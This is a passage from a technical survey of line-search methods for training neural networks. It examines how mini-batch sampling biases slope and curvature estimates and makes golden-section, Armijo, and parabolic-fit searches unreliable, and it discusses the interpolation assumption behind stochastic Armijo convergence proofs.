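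Mutschler and Zell also compared the curves by shifting each one so that its minimum was at zero and computing the mean absolute difference between every pair. For SGD without momentum, they used distances from −0.2 to 0.2, which always included the minimum. Beyond the first ten lines, the differences stayed below 0.3 and clustered around 0.01. On the ResNet-18 they clustered around 0.005 after the first 20 lines, and on the MobileNetV2 around 0.01 after the first 25. Consecutive lines were especially similar. At 100 positions in parameter space, they also measured the full-batch loss along the gradients of several different mini-batches, and it had a similar shape along all of them.

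#### The mini-batch that sets the direction

On every line, the loss of the mini-batch whose gradient set the direction fell more steeply at the start than the full-batch loss did. Without momentum, that mini-batch's loss was also lower and steeper than that of any other mini-batch.

Along d = −∇L_B, the mini-batch loss initially falls more steeply on average than the full-batch loss, because d is the direction in which the loss on that particular mini-batch decreases fastest. At α = 0, the slope of the mini-batch loss is −‖∇L_B‖² and the slope of the full-batch loss is −∇L · ∇L_B. Averaged over random mini-batches, these slopes are −(‖∇L‖² + V) and −‖∇L‖², where V is the variance of the mini-batch gradient summed over all parameters, so the mini-batch slope is steeper by V.

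#### A learning rate that lands on the minimum

Mutschler and Zell compared where different step rules would land on these curves. A fixed learning rate of 0.05 came close to the minimum of the full-batch loss on nearly every line. The distance to that minimum was almost proportional to ‖∇L_B‖, and SGD's step length is a constant times ‖∇L_B‖. Plain SGD with this learning rate therefore amounted to an almost exact line search on the full-batch loss. The proportionality weakened late in training. On the ResNet-18 it held only at the beginning, and with momentum the match was looser throughout.

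The learning rate that trained the network best was 0.1, twice 0.05. (The caption of the figure comparing the two runs gives 0.01, but the main text gives 0.1 as the best of six values tried.) If a curve is exactly a parabola and a step with 0.05 lands on its minimum, a step with 0.1 lands on the opposite side at the same height as the starting point, so the full-batch loss does not fall at all. The real steps overshot the minimum by a wide margin, and this improved training because of its effect on later steps. All the measured lines come from the run with a learning rate of 0.1, so the result for 0.05 describes hypothetical steps from points that this run reached. A separate run trained with 0.05 did worse.

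For batch sizes from 32 to 256, Mutschler and Zell found that doubling the batch halved the initial slope, and with it the length of the SGD step, which would make a larger batch act like a smaller learning rate. Their method probably explains part of this result. They added examples to the original mini-batch and measured the slope along the original line, rather than retraining with larger batches. Half of a doubled batch then consists of the examples that set the direction. The loss on the other half falls much less steeply along that direction, so the average slope drops by nearly half. A fresh batch of 256 would set its own direction, and when sampling noise dominates, its gradient would be shorter than that of a batch of 128 by a factor of about 1.4 rather than 2.

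The three networks in this study are all image classifiers trained on 4,000 images, and Mutschler and Zell ask readers to treat the results with caution. The curves also end at a distance of 0.5, so a search that starts with a much longer interval would leave the region they measured, and the loss may not be unimodal there. On the two-weight line, for example, the loss is unimodal up to α = 1/6, but the second minimum lies just beyond.

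### Language models

The training loss of a language model is not convex. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured curvature during the pretraining of models with up to 787 million parameters and found directions of negative curvature throughout. The magnitude of the negative curvature was typically less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature. These measurements don't determine the loss's shape along the update direction, because a loss can curve downward in one direction and upward in another.

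Tran and colleagues checked the update direction itself, using the loss on the current mini-batch. A convex curve never dips below its tangent, so they tested whether the loss at the previous parameters lay above the tangent at the new ones. On average, the test passed for GPT-2 and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For the language model BERT, the result kept switching between passing and failing, and for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet the test failed throughout. The ImageNet failure shows that the mini-batch loss was not convex between steps, but a non-convex curve can still be unimodal. Passing is also weak evidence, since the test uses only the two ends of each line.

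Results in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also support a parabola. The researchers trained a GPT model with 124 million parameters and used the slope and curvature at the start of each update to predict how much the loss on the training batch would fall. The prediction closely matched the actual drop for Adam and was slightly too small for Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales each matrix of gradients. They checked the prediction at only one point per line, the end of the update.

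In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) searched along the update direction for the step size at which the loss climbs back to its starting value. On a parabola with initial slope −p and curvature k, this step size is α = 2p/k, which gives a prediction to compare with the search result. The two agreed closely on a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, including in a run that used all 50,000 images in every batch. On transformers with about 100 million parameters, the prediction and the search result followed similar trends.

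Kalra and colleagues' search doubles or halves the step size until the loss crosses its starting value, then narrows the interval by bisection, which takes five or six evaluations in all. If a curve crossed its starting value several times, the search would return only one crossing, without indicating that there were others. They also ran the search on OLMo-2, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, using batches about one-sixtieth the size of those used to train it. For this model they reported only the crossing point, not the parabola's prediction, so the result shows how far a step can go and still lower the loss, but not the shape of the curve in between.

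In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a sign that large models overshoot as the ResNet-20 did. They pretrained a 130-million-parameter model using Muon without momentum, and the curvature along the updates rose to about the level at which a step leaves the expected loss unchanged. On a parabola, such a step covers twice the distance to the minimum.

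## How does mini-batch sampling break the assumption?

During ordinary training, a line search has to work with mini-batch losses. If it uses the same examples for every evaluation, the curve is smooth but its minimum is usually in the wrong place. If it draws new examples each time, the values vary so much that almost any point can look like a minimum.

### Static and dynamic sampling

Suppose a search along the direction d evaluates the loss at step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on. With static sampling, it draws one mini-batch B and uses it every time:

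F_B(αᵢ) = L_B(x + αᵢd).

With dynamic sampling, it draws a new mini-batch Bᵢ for the i-th evaluation:

F̃(αᵢ) = L_{Bᵢ}(x + αᵢd).

In *Gradient-only line searches*, Kafka and Wilke trace dynamic sampling in line searches back to work by Mahsereci and Hennig. The distinction between dynamic and static sampling matters only when there is a search. *Empirical study towards understanding line search approximations for training neural networks* points out that plain SGD computes the loss once per direction, so the two are the same.

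Papers in this area often describe static sampling as having high bias and low variance, and dynamic sampling as the reverse. "Bias" here means an error that stays the same throughout one search, so further evaluations on the same mini-batch can't average it out. Under dynamic sampling, the error changes with each evaluation, so averaging many evaluations would approach the full-batch curve, but the classical searches do no averaging.

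Kafka and Wilke evaluated the loss of a small network along one line, using training data from the Iris dataset, which has measurements of 150 flowers. They split the training data into four mini-batches. Each mini-batch gave a smooth curve with a minimum at a different step size. When they instead chose one of the four at random for each evaluation, the points jumped between the four curves, and local minima appeared at the jumps all along the line.

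### Static sampling: the minimum is in the wrong place

A static curve differs from the full-batch curve by an error that varies smoothly with α. A constant error leaves comparisons between points unchanged because it raises or lowers every point equally. A slope error, however, moves the minimum. For example, adding bα to the parabola F(α) = ½(α − 1)² moves its minimum from 1 to 1 − b.

If the search direction were independent of the mini-batch, the tilt would average to zero over many searches. But SGD usually computes the direction and the loss curve from the same mini-batch, which makes the tilt negative on average.

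#### Why the slope is too steep

As the previous section noted, the mini-batch that set the direction overstates the slope at the start of the line, on average by the variance V of its gradient. To see how V depends on the mini-batch size, write g for the full-batch gradient and g_B for the mini-batch gradient. With d = −g_B, the slope of the mini-batch loss is

F_B′(0) = d · g_B = −‖g_B‖².

Now split the mini-batch gradient into the full-batch gradient and a sampling error, g_B = g + e. Then

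‖g_B‖² = ‖g‖² + 2g·e + ‖e‖².

The error e averages to zero over random mini-batches, so the middle term does too. The last term is a square and can't cancel. If the search draws the |B| examples independently, e is the average of |B| independent deviations from g, and its mean squared length is tr Σ/|B|. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, and its trace tr Σ is the mean squared distance between one example's gradient and g. The average slope is therefore

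−(‖g‖² + tr Σ/|B|).

The loss on a fresh mini-batch B′ would have the slope d · g_{B′} = −g_B · g_{B′}. The sampling errors of the two mini-batches are independent, so their product averages to zero, and the average slope is −‖g‖², the same as for the full-batch loss. The excess V is therefore tr Σ/|B|.

Training programs usually draw a mini-batch without repeating any example. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the correction for this, which multiplies the noise term by 1 − (|B| − 1)/(N − 1). *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) gives the same factor for the whole covariance matrix. The factor is 0.997 for a mini-batch of 128 from the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, so the correction hardly matters there. The factor reaches zero when the mini-batch is the whole training set.

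Suppose a training set consists of two mini-batches with gradients (1, √3) and (1, −√3). The full-batch gradient is g = (1, 0), so ‖g‖² = 1. Each mini-batch gradient has squared length 4, so the noise term is 3. Along the negative gradient of the first mini-batch, the loss on that mini-batch has slope −4. The loss on the second mini-batch has slope −(1 − 3) = 2, so it rises from the start. The full-batch slope is the average of the two, −1.

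#### What the steep slope does to the step

Suppose both mini-batch losses in this example have curvature 1 along the line. Up to constants, the full-batch loss is then ½(α − 1)² and the loss on the first mini-batch is ½(α − 4)². An exact search on that mini-batch returns α = 4, which is four times the step that minimizes the full-batch loss. This step raises the full-batch loss from 0.5 to 4.5.

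The static curve in this example is a parabola, so it satisfies the unimodality assumption. It decreases throughout [0, 3], so golden-section search would correctly converge to the right-hand end, where the full-batch loss is 2. Armijo backtracking with c = 0.1 does no better, because its condition holds on the mini-batch curve for every step up to 7.2, but only steps shorter than 2 lower the full-batch loss.

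More generally, if the slope is r times too steep and the curvature is right, the search goes r times too far. The full-batch loss then falls only if r is below 2, so the noise term must be smaller than ‖g‖². Larger mini-batches help because the noise term is proportional to 1/|B|. The following table uses the same parabola, with an assumed noise term of 3 for a mini-batch of 128 and each slope set to its average.

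| Mini-batch size | Noise term | Slope too steep by a factor of | Full-batch loss after the step (0.5 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 256 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.125 |
| 384 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 512 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.28 |
| 1,024 | 0.375 | 1.375 | 0.07 |
| 2,048 | 0.1875 | 1.1875 | 0.02 |

Mutschler and Zell's measurements on their ResNet-20 also support this. They tested a search that fits a parabola to the mini-batch loss, and its steps lowered the full-batch loss almost as much as possible once the mini-batch reached 512 images. Because they used a small training set and unchanged search directions, the 512 figure can't be assumed to apply to other problems.

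#### Near the solution

The ratio of noise to gradient usually changes during training. Close to a minimum of the full-batch loss, ‖g‖² approaches zero, but the gradients of individual examples may still disagree. The slope error is then many times larger than the slope.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, use a model with one parameter x and two training examples. The losses on the two examples are ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)², so the full-batch loss is ½x² + ½, which has its minimum of 0.5 at x = 0. With one example per mini-batch, SGD at a fixed learning rate η never settles at 0, because each step moves x toward the minimum of the sampled example's loss, at 1 or −1. The mean squared distance of x from 0 approaches η/(2 − η), so at η = 0.1 the average full-batch loss approaches about 0.526.

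An exact line search on one example always jumps to that example's minimum, at 1 or −1. The full-batch loss is 1 at both points, so the search never reaches a loss below 1. Although each step is optimal for its mini-batch, the final loss is higher than with a small fixed learning rate. This model is an extreme case, because no value of x minimizes the loss on both examples.

#### The curvature is too high as well

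The calculations so far used the same curvature for the mini-batch and full-batch losses. In real networks, the mini-batch that set the direction tends to have too high a curvature along it as well as too steep a slope, and the higher curvature shortens the step. If the slope is r times the full-batch slope and the curvature is c times the full-batch curvature, a line search on a parabola goes r/c times the distance to the full-batch minimum. In the example with r = 4, doubling the curvature would shorten the step from 4 to 2, where the full-batch loss is the same as at the start.

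Andreyev and Beneventano measured the average curvature of mini-batch losses along their own gradients while training image classifiers on CIFAR-10. It was generally higher than the sharpness of the full-batch loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction. The mini-batch losses must therefore have curved more, on average, than the full-batch loss did along the same search directions. The gap between mini-batch curvature and full-batch sharpness grew as the mini-batches got smaller.

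Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) attribute the errors in mini-batch slope and curvature to regression to the mean in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*. A direction with extreme slope or curvature on one mini-batch is usually less extreme on the others. They computed the 100 directions of highest curvature on a mini-batch of 512 for an image classifier fully trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 image classes. Along these directions, the mini-batch curvature was roughly ten times the full-batch curvature.

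That factor overstates the effect in an ordinary line search, because Tatzel and colleagues picked those directions for their curvature. They also tested the conjugate gradient method, which minimizes a quadratic model of the loss through a series of exact line searches along directions built from gradients. Along these directions the curvature error was smaller and the slope error larger. The mini-batch loss always fell at first, but along most of the directions the full-batch loss rose, so a search on the full-batch loss would have gone the opposite way. They call the excess curvature "accidentally beneficial" here, because it shortens steps in a harmful direction.

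A further experiment suggests that the problem was measuring the step size on the same data as the direction. Tatzel and colleagues compared conjugate gradient runs on one mini-batch of 1,024 images with runs that took directions from one mini-batch of 512 and step sizes from another. The single-batch runs soon diverged, while the two-batch runs remained stable even though their steps tended to be longer. The network was already fully trained, which is when the full-batch gradient is small and the slope error is largest.

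Whether the two errors cancel depends on the network and the stage of training. In Mutschler and Zell's measurements, they did not cancel well enough, so exact line searches on the mini-batch loss performed poorly when judged by the full-batch loss.

### Dynamic sampling: every evaluation is a new draw

With dynamic sampling, the search evaluates a different function each time, and evaluating the same α twice gives two different answers. Mahsereci and Hennig (2017), in *Probabilistic Line Searches for Stochastic Optimization*, model each value as the full-batch loss plus Gaussian noise:

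yᵢ = F(αᵢ) + σεᵢ,

where εᵢ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. The central limit theorem supports this form, since a mini-batch loss is an average over many randomly chosen examples. Kafka and Wilke prefer to describe the loss as discontinuous instead of noisy, because the number of possible mini-batches is finite. Even 10 examples out of the 150 in Iris can be chosen in about 10¹⁵ ways, however, so the Gaussian model is a reasonable working description.

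The examples below use σ = 0.1, which corresponds to mini-batches of 128 if the losses on individual examples have a standard deviation of about 1.1.

#### False minima

Suppose the full-batch loss is flat along the line, so any differences between the measured losses are pure noise. A grid point looks like a local minimum if its value is lower than both neighbors'. Among three independent draws, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so this happens at a third of interior grid points on average, whatever the size or distribution of the noise. The bracketing phase of a classical line search looks for this pattern.

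A slope in the true loss does little to prevent false minima if the grid is fine. For example, sampling F(α) = ½(α − 1)² on [0, 3] in 100 equal steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, gives about 32 false minima on average. Even at α = 3, where the curve is steepest, neighboring points differ by only 0.06 in true loss, and a point there still has a 29% chance of looking like a minimum. A finer grid has more false minima because the true difference between neighbors shrinks with the spacing while the noise stays the same.

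Kafka and Wilke (2020), in *Resolving learning rates adaptively by locating Stochastic Non-Negative Associated Gradient Projection Points*, counted false minima on a real network using Glass1, a dataset of 214 glass samples in six classes. They moved along one line from α = 0 to α = 10 in steps of 0.1, drawing a new mini-batch at every point to compute the loss and the directional derivative. They repeated this 100 times for each mini-batch size.

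On the full dataset, the loss had one minimum, at α = 2.5, and the slope changed from negative to positive there. With mini-batches of 10 examples, local minima of the loss appeared almost everywhere from α = 0.5 to 10, but the slope changed from negative to positive only between 2 and 3.

The spacing of the grid helps explain the difference. At a distance t from the minimum of a parabola with curvature k, two neighboring points a small distance h apart differ in loss by about kth, while the slope at either point is about kt. On a grid with steps of 0.1, comparing neighboring losses therefore requires detecting a difference about a tenth the size of the slope. Noise can still reverse the sign of the slope, but on Glass1 this happened almost only near the true minimum, where the slope is close to zero.

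Kafka and Wilke searched along the negative gradient of the full-dataset loss, which an ordinary training run does not compute. Because no mini-batch set the direction, their search isolates the effect of the jumps. If the gradient of a small mini-batch set the direction, part of the movement would be along the sampling error, and the slopes on other mini-batches would vary more relative to their average. The narrow range from 2 to 3 is therefore probably a favorable case, and it comes from one line through the parameter space of a very small network.

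Two other measurements gave similar results for the loss values. On Iris, Kafka and Wilke found that false minima were spread almost uniformly along the line, while slope changes clustered around the true minimum. *Empirical study towards understanding line search approximations for training neural networks* used logistic regression, a model without hidden layers, on a breast-cancer dataset with 400 training examples. The range of the false minima hardly narrowed as the mini-batch grew from 50 to 200 examples, even though the noise fell to 38% of its level at 50 if the mini-batches had no repeated examples. The range collapsed only when the batch contained all 400. Moderately larger mini-batches thus did little to make the loss curve look unimodal.

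#### Golden-section search with noise

A search doesn't evaluate every grid point, so the number of false minima doesn't determine how badly it will perform. Golden-section search starts with points that are far apart. The following table shows its comparisons on F(α) = ½(α − 1)² over [0, 3], as in the first section, but with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every value. The difference between two noisy values then has a standard deviation of 0.141. Each row gives the chance that the noise puts the two values in the wrong order, assuming that all earlier comparisons were correct.

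| Interval | Points compared | True difference in loss | Chance of the wrong order | Effect of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 3] | 1.146 and 1.854 | 0.354 | 0.6% | loses the minimum |
| [0, 1.854] | 0.708 and 1.146 | 0.032 | 41% | keeps [0, 1.146], which still contains it |
| [0.708, 1.854] | 1.146 and 1.416 | 0.076 | 30% | loses the minimum |
| [0.708, 1.416] | 0.979 and 1.146 | 0.010 | 47% | keeps [0.979, 1.416], which still contains it |

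The first comparison is nearly always right. The second is wrong almost half the time, because the two points lie on opposite sides of the minimum and have almost the same loss. An error there does not discard the minimum immediately, but it changes which points the search compares next, and later errors can then discard the minimum. About one search in seven has lost the minimum after three comparisons, accounting for the search's reuse of earlier values.

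Once a search discards the part of the interval that contains the minimum, every later evaluation falls inside the part that remains. The search then appears increasingly precise as it converges to a point that may be far from the minimum. Mahsereci and Hennig attribute the failure of classical searches to this "sequence of hard decisions", which also makes them efficient when the function values are exact.

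More steps don't help either. Any two points within 0.5 of the minimum differ in true loss by at most 0.125, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. The search on exact values needed 13 evaluations to reach a width of 0.01, and with noise most of those evaluations are not useful. Averaging could restore the precision, but it would take an impractical number of evaluations. The true losses at α = 1 and α = 1.01 differ by 0.00005, so the search would need about eight million evaluations at each point to reduce the noise in their difference to that size.

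Training can work despite this noise, because a poor step can still lower the loss. On the parabola, every step between 0 and 2 lowers it. Kafka and Wilke trained networks with one or two hidden layers on 22 small datasets, for a total of 43 problems, and drew a new mini-batch of 10 examples for every evaluation. They ran golden-section search to a tolerance of 10⁻¹², far finer than the data could support, yet it was the best of their four line searches on 3 of the 43 problems. On networks with one hidden layer, it had a lower average validation error than a bisection search on the sign of the slope, although its training error was higher. On networks with two hidden layers, the bisection search did better and needed less computation.

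#### The Armijo test with noise

Armijo backtracking does not narrow an interval, so it cannot discard the part containing the minimum. But its test compares two noisy losses, one at the start and one at the trial step. With the same parabola and noise, c = 0.1 and an exact initial slope, the test accepts a step with the following probabilities.

| Step size | Without noise | Chance of passing with noise |
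|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | passes | 53% |
| 0.1 | passes | 73% |
| 1 | passes | 99.8% |
| 1.5 | passes | 94% |
| 2 | fails | 8% |

Long steps that lower the loss a great deal still pass the test almost every time, but the test is unreliable for short steps. The argument that backtracking must stop depends on the curve lying below the test line for all small enough steps. As α shrinks, the gap between the curve and the line vanishes while the noise stays the same size, so whether a step passes becomes random. The search still stops eventually, but only because one of the steps passes by chance.

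The same thing happens to steps of any length once training has made the possible gains small. Suppose the best step along a line would lower the loss by only 0.01, so Armijo's condition requires only a negligible decrease. With noise of 0.1, the test rejects that step about 47% of the time and accepts a step that raises the loss by 0.05 about 36% of the time.

The slope error makes the test wrong in the other direction. If the search uses −‖g_B‖² as the initial slope and evaluates the losses on fresh mini-batches, the test line is too steep for those losses. A slope that is four times too steep turns c = 0.1 into an effective c of 0.4. With c = 0.2, the effective value is 0.8, and the test on the parabola accepts steps only up to 0.4 even without noise in the loss values. If the slope is more than five times too steep, c = 0.2 requires a larger decrease than any convex curve can have, so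 a step passes only if noise makes the measured decrease large enough.

Kafka and Wilke included an Armijo search with c = 0.2 in their comparison on the 43 problems. If the first trial step passed, the search kept doubling the step until the test failed, then took the longest step that had passed. If the first trial step failed, the search halved the step until it passed. The first trial step in each run was 10⁻⁸, the shortest allowed, and every later search started from the previous step. Averaged over the problems, this search failed to reach a useful solution in 3,000 iterations.

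The coin tosses are a likely explanation. At steps near 10⁻⁸, the true change in loss is far too small to detect with 10 examples, so each test passes about half the time. When the first trial passes, the search doubles the step once on average before a test fails. When the first trial fails, it halves the step twice on average before one passes. Over many iterations, the step size therefore tends to shrink by a factor of about 1.4 per iteration until it reaches the lower limit. A search that starts at that limit will rarely reach a step of around 1, which is 27 doublings away. Starting from a larger step would only delay this drift, because noise would still give short steps an even chance of failing when they should pass.

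## Does it help to keep the same mini-batch during the search?

Keeping the same mini-batch gives the search a fixed curve, so Armijo backtracking is again guaranteed to stop. But the accepted step is chosen for that mini-batch, and it suits the full-batch loss only if the same parameters are close to best for every training example. Many image classifiers come near this condition because they are large enough to fit every training image, but language models in pretraining probably do not.

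### The stochastic Armijo search

Vaswani, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Painless Stochastic Gradient*, apply the Armijo condition to one mini-batch at a time. Write g_B for the mini-batch gradient ∇L_B(x). Along the search direction −g_B the initial slope is −‖g_B‖², so the condition becomes

L_B(x − αg_B) ≤ L_B(x) − c·α·‖g_B‖².

Both losses come from the same examples. One training step runs as follows:

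1. Draw a mini-batch B and compute its loss and gradient, as in ordinary SGD.
2. Set the trial step size to the previously accepted one times γ^(|B|/N), where γ is a constant above 1.
3. Compute the loss of the same mini-batch at the trial point.
4. If the condition holds, move there. Otherwise multiply the step size by 0.9 and return to 3.

The reset rule in the second line is a compromise. Starting every search from a large fixed step size would take many backtracks, but starting from the previously accepted step size would never let it grow, which slowed training in practice. With γ = 2, the value used for neural networks, the trial step size can at most double in one epoch.

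This rule also keeps the search's extra computation small. On CIFAR-10 with mini-batches of 128, the trial step size grows by only 0.18% per step, so a 10% cut cancels about 59 steps of growth. If the step size stays roughly level over a long stretch, the search therefore backtracks about once every 59 steps, and nearly all other steps pass at the first trial. Vaswani and colleagues measured about one extra forward pass per step on average. In the CIFAR-10 compute table's units, a step takes 3 instead of 2.

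The first section's lower bound on the step size from backtracking also holds for the mini-batch loss. Let K_B be the most that the mini-batch gradient can change per unit of distance. Every α up to 2(1 − c)/K_B then satisfies the condition, so a search that takes the largest acceptable step size below a cap α_max returns at least the smaller of 2(1 − c)/K_B and α_max. Backtracking that cuts the step size by 10% at a time can return up to 10% less than this, and the result can be smaller still if the reset rule starts the search at a lower step size. With c = ½, 2(1 − c)/K_B is 1/K_B, a standard step size in the theory of gradient descent, and the search does not need K_B as an input.

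### Where the convergence proof uses interpolation

A good step on one mini-batch need not help on the others. Vaswani and colleagues close this gap by assuming interpolation: one parameter setting x* minimizes the loss of every training example at once. Their proof for convex losses follows the squared distance to x*. Writing x⁺ for the parameters after the step,

‖x⁺ − x*‖² = ‖x − x*‖² − 2α·g_B·(x − x*) + α²‖g_B‖².

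Convexity makes g_B·(x − x*) at least L_B(x) − L_B(x*), so the middle term brings the parameters closer to x*. The last term pushes them away, and the Armijo condition limits it, because it implies

α²‖g_B‖² ≤ (α/c)·(L_B(x) − L_B(x⁺)).

Interpolation enters here. Since x* minimizes the loss of this mini-batch, L_B(x⁺) cannot be lower than L_B(x*), and the proof may put L_B(x*) in its place:

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − α(2 − 1/c)·(L_B(x) − L_B(x*)).

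Interpolation also guarantees that the last bracket is never negative, so if c is at least ½, no mini-batch can move the parameters farther from x*. Averaging over mini-batches and summing over T steps gives the convergence rate. With c = ⅔ and a large cap, the expected full-batch loss at the average of the run's parameters is within 3K_max·‖x₀ − x*‖²/T of the minimum, where x₀ is the starting point and K_max is the largest K_B. Full-batch gradient descent has the same 1/T rate, but each of its steps uses the whole training set.

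For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, Vaswani and colleagues assume the strong growth condition, which limits the average of ‖g_B‖² to at most ρ‖g‖² at every x, where g is the full-batch gradient. In the terms of the previous section, the mini-batch slope may be at most ρ times too steep on average. The condition also implies that every mini-batch gradient is zero wherever g is zero. The theorem further requires capping the step size below 2/(ρK), where K is the smoothness constant of the full-batch loss. Nobody knows ρ or K for a real network, which makes the method less appealing as a way to avoid tuning.

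The convex theorems also don't cover the experiments, because they require c ≥ ½ and Vaswani and colleagues train their networks with c = 0.1. At that value the factor 2 − 1/c is −8, so the inequality above would allow the distance to x* to grow.

### Two examples with different minima

The one-parameter model from the previous section, whose two training examples have losses f₁ = ½(x − 1)² and f₂ = ½(x + 1)², shows what happens without interpolation.

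When the search draws f₁, the loss along the line is a scaled copy of the parabola from the first section, so the Armijo condition accepts step sizes up to 2(1 − c). With c = ½, the largest allowed step size is 1, which takes x to 1. As soon as the search draws f₂, it takes x to −1. Like an exact line search, the Armijo search jumps between these two points and never reaches the optimum at 0.

Changing c does not fix this. With the largest allowed step size, the mean squared distance from 0 settles at (1 − c)/c, and the average full-batch loss settles at 1/(2c).

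| c | Largest allowed step size | Long-run average of the full-batch loss (minimum 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.556 |

The proof fails where it used interpolation. At the optimum x* = 0, the loss f₁ is ½, but after the step it is 0, so L_B(x⁺) is lower than L_B(x*). The lower bound on the step size, which helps under interpolation, is harmful here. SGD can approach 0 if its learning rate shrinks over time, but the Armijo search keeps accepting step sizes of at least 2(1 − c)/K_B, however close x is to the solution.

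If the second loss were (3/2)(x − 1)², both losses would have their minimum at x = 1. A search with c = ½ on either example would then reach that minimum in a single step.

### Results on neural networks

Vaswani and colleagues first tested the role of interpolation by training a model to reproduce a fixed 10 × 6 matrix as a product of two matrices. The inner dimension of the product determined whether an exact fit was possible. With inner dimension 10, it was, and the Armijo search reduced the loss at a geometric rate to machine precision. With inner dimension 4, the loss levelled off above zero with every optimizer, although the line searches reached that level sooner. Small violations of interpolation did less harm. The search performed well on all four classification tasks with kernel models, even though only one satisfied interpolation.

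The neural network experiments used a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on MNIST, and a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every method trained on mini-batches of 128 with five random seeds, for 100 epochs on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. The search started from a step size of 1, with a maximum of 10.

The Armijo search gave the best training loss and test accuracy throughout, ahead of Adam and of SGD with the best constant learning rate from a grid (0.1 for the CIFAR-10 networks). Its step size rose and fell during training in a pattern like cosine annealing, a hand-designed schedule that lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-34, any c between 0.1 and 0.5 gave reasonable results, and raising the initial step size from 1 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

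The comparison favors the search in two ways. The competing methods ran without learning-rate schedules, which practitioners normally use with SGD. All methods also ran without weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. Weight decay adds the same term to every example's loss, and in general no parameter setting then minimizes all the losses at once. Leaving it out therefore made the experiments better suited to interpolation.

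### Fitting a parabola

Backtracking only asks for a sufficient drop. Mutschler and Zell, in *Parabolic Approximation Line Search for DNNs*, instead aim for the minimum of the mini-batch loss along the line, and they find it with one extra loss value. Let the search direction have length 1, and let F be the loss of the current mini-batch along it. The search evaluates F(0), the slope F′(0) = −‖g_B‖, and F(m) at a short measuring distance m. These three numbers fix a parabola with leading coefficient

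a = (F(m) − F(0) − F′(0)·m)/m²,

and its minimum is at

α = −F′(0)/(2a).

For F(α) = ½(α − 1)² with m = 0.1, we have F(0) = 0.5, F′(0) = −1 and F(0.1) = 0.405. These values give a = 0.5 and α = 1, the exact minimizer.

The formula would be useless with dynamic sampling. If each loss value had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the error in a would have a standard deviation of about 14, while a itself is 0.5. For the same reason, Mutschler and Zell reuse the network's random numbers during a search, such as those dropout uses to choose which units to switch off.

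If a is zero or negative, the parabola has no minimum, and the search moves by m, since F(m) is certain to be lower than F(0). An upper limit of about 3.16 on the step size guards against bad fits. The method also lengthens each step by a constant factor, because the fitted parabolas were slightly too narrow. Each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as an Armijo search that accepts its first trial step.

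The evidence for fitting a parabola is empirical. Mutschler and Zell evaluated the mini-batch loss at 50 points on each of the first 10,000 update lines for four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and most of the curves were convex near the start. For networks on MNIST and the CIFAR datasets, the angle between the gradient and the search direction at the estimated minimum stayed near 90°, as it would at a true minimum, but it deviated more on ImageNet. The loss was rarely convex along random directions, so the result applies only to gradient-like directions.

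They then trained more than 4,500 networks, including a ResNet-32, a MobileNetV2, an EfficientNet-B0 and a DenseNet-40 on both CIFAR datasets, two larger networks on ImageNet, and a text model on *War and Peace*. In most cases the parabolic search lowered the training loss faster and further than the other optimizers. It matched Adam and RMSProp, a related adaptive method, on validation and test accuracy, but SGD with a hand-made schedule did better. The search also took more time per step than the methods without a search. Their convergence proof covers only quadratic losses.

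In the same experiments, the stochastic Armijo search reached the lowest training loss on a few problems, but on most it trained poorly and did worse on new data. To rule out a mistake, Mutschler and Zell repeated the ResNet-34 experiment of Vaswani and colleagues and got the same good results. They conclude that interpolation does not always hold on the tasks they tried. Network size fits this explanation, since a ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters and a ResNet-32 only about half a million. But Mutschler and Zell did not test whether interpolation failed, so other differences between the setups could also be responsible.

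The parabolic search has the same weakness without interpolation: on the model with two examples, it would also jump between 1 and −1.

### Letting the loss rise

The Armijo condition demands a decrease on every mini-batch. Galli, Rauhut and Schmidt (2023), in *Don't be so Monotone*, argue that this makes steps smaller than necessary, since the mini-batch loss is not the function that training is meant to minimize. They replace L_B(x) on the right-hand side with a reference value C:

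L_B(x − αg_B) ≤ C − c·α·‖g_B‖².

The reference value C is a running average of the mini-batch losses so far, or the current loss if that is higher. A constant ξ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the average gives to older losses, and ξ = 0 gives the ordinary Armijo condition. After many steps, the new average is about ξ times the old reference value plus 1 − ξ times the current loss. If ξ = 0.5, the old value is 0.6 and the current loss is 0.4, then C = 0.5, and the step may raise the loss of this mini-batch from 0.4 to almost 0.5. If the current loss is 0.8 instead, then C = 0.8 and the loss must decrease as usual. The allowed increase therefore depends partly on which examples are sampled, and tends to be larger for a mini-batch of easy examples.

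For the initial trial, they use the Polyak step size

α = L_B(x)/(p·‖g_B‖²), with p between 0 and 1,

subject to a cap. On a parabola with minimum value 0 and p = ½, this is the exact minimizer. The formula assumes that the mini-batch loss can reach zero.

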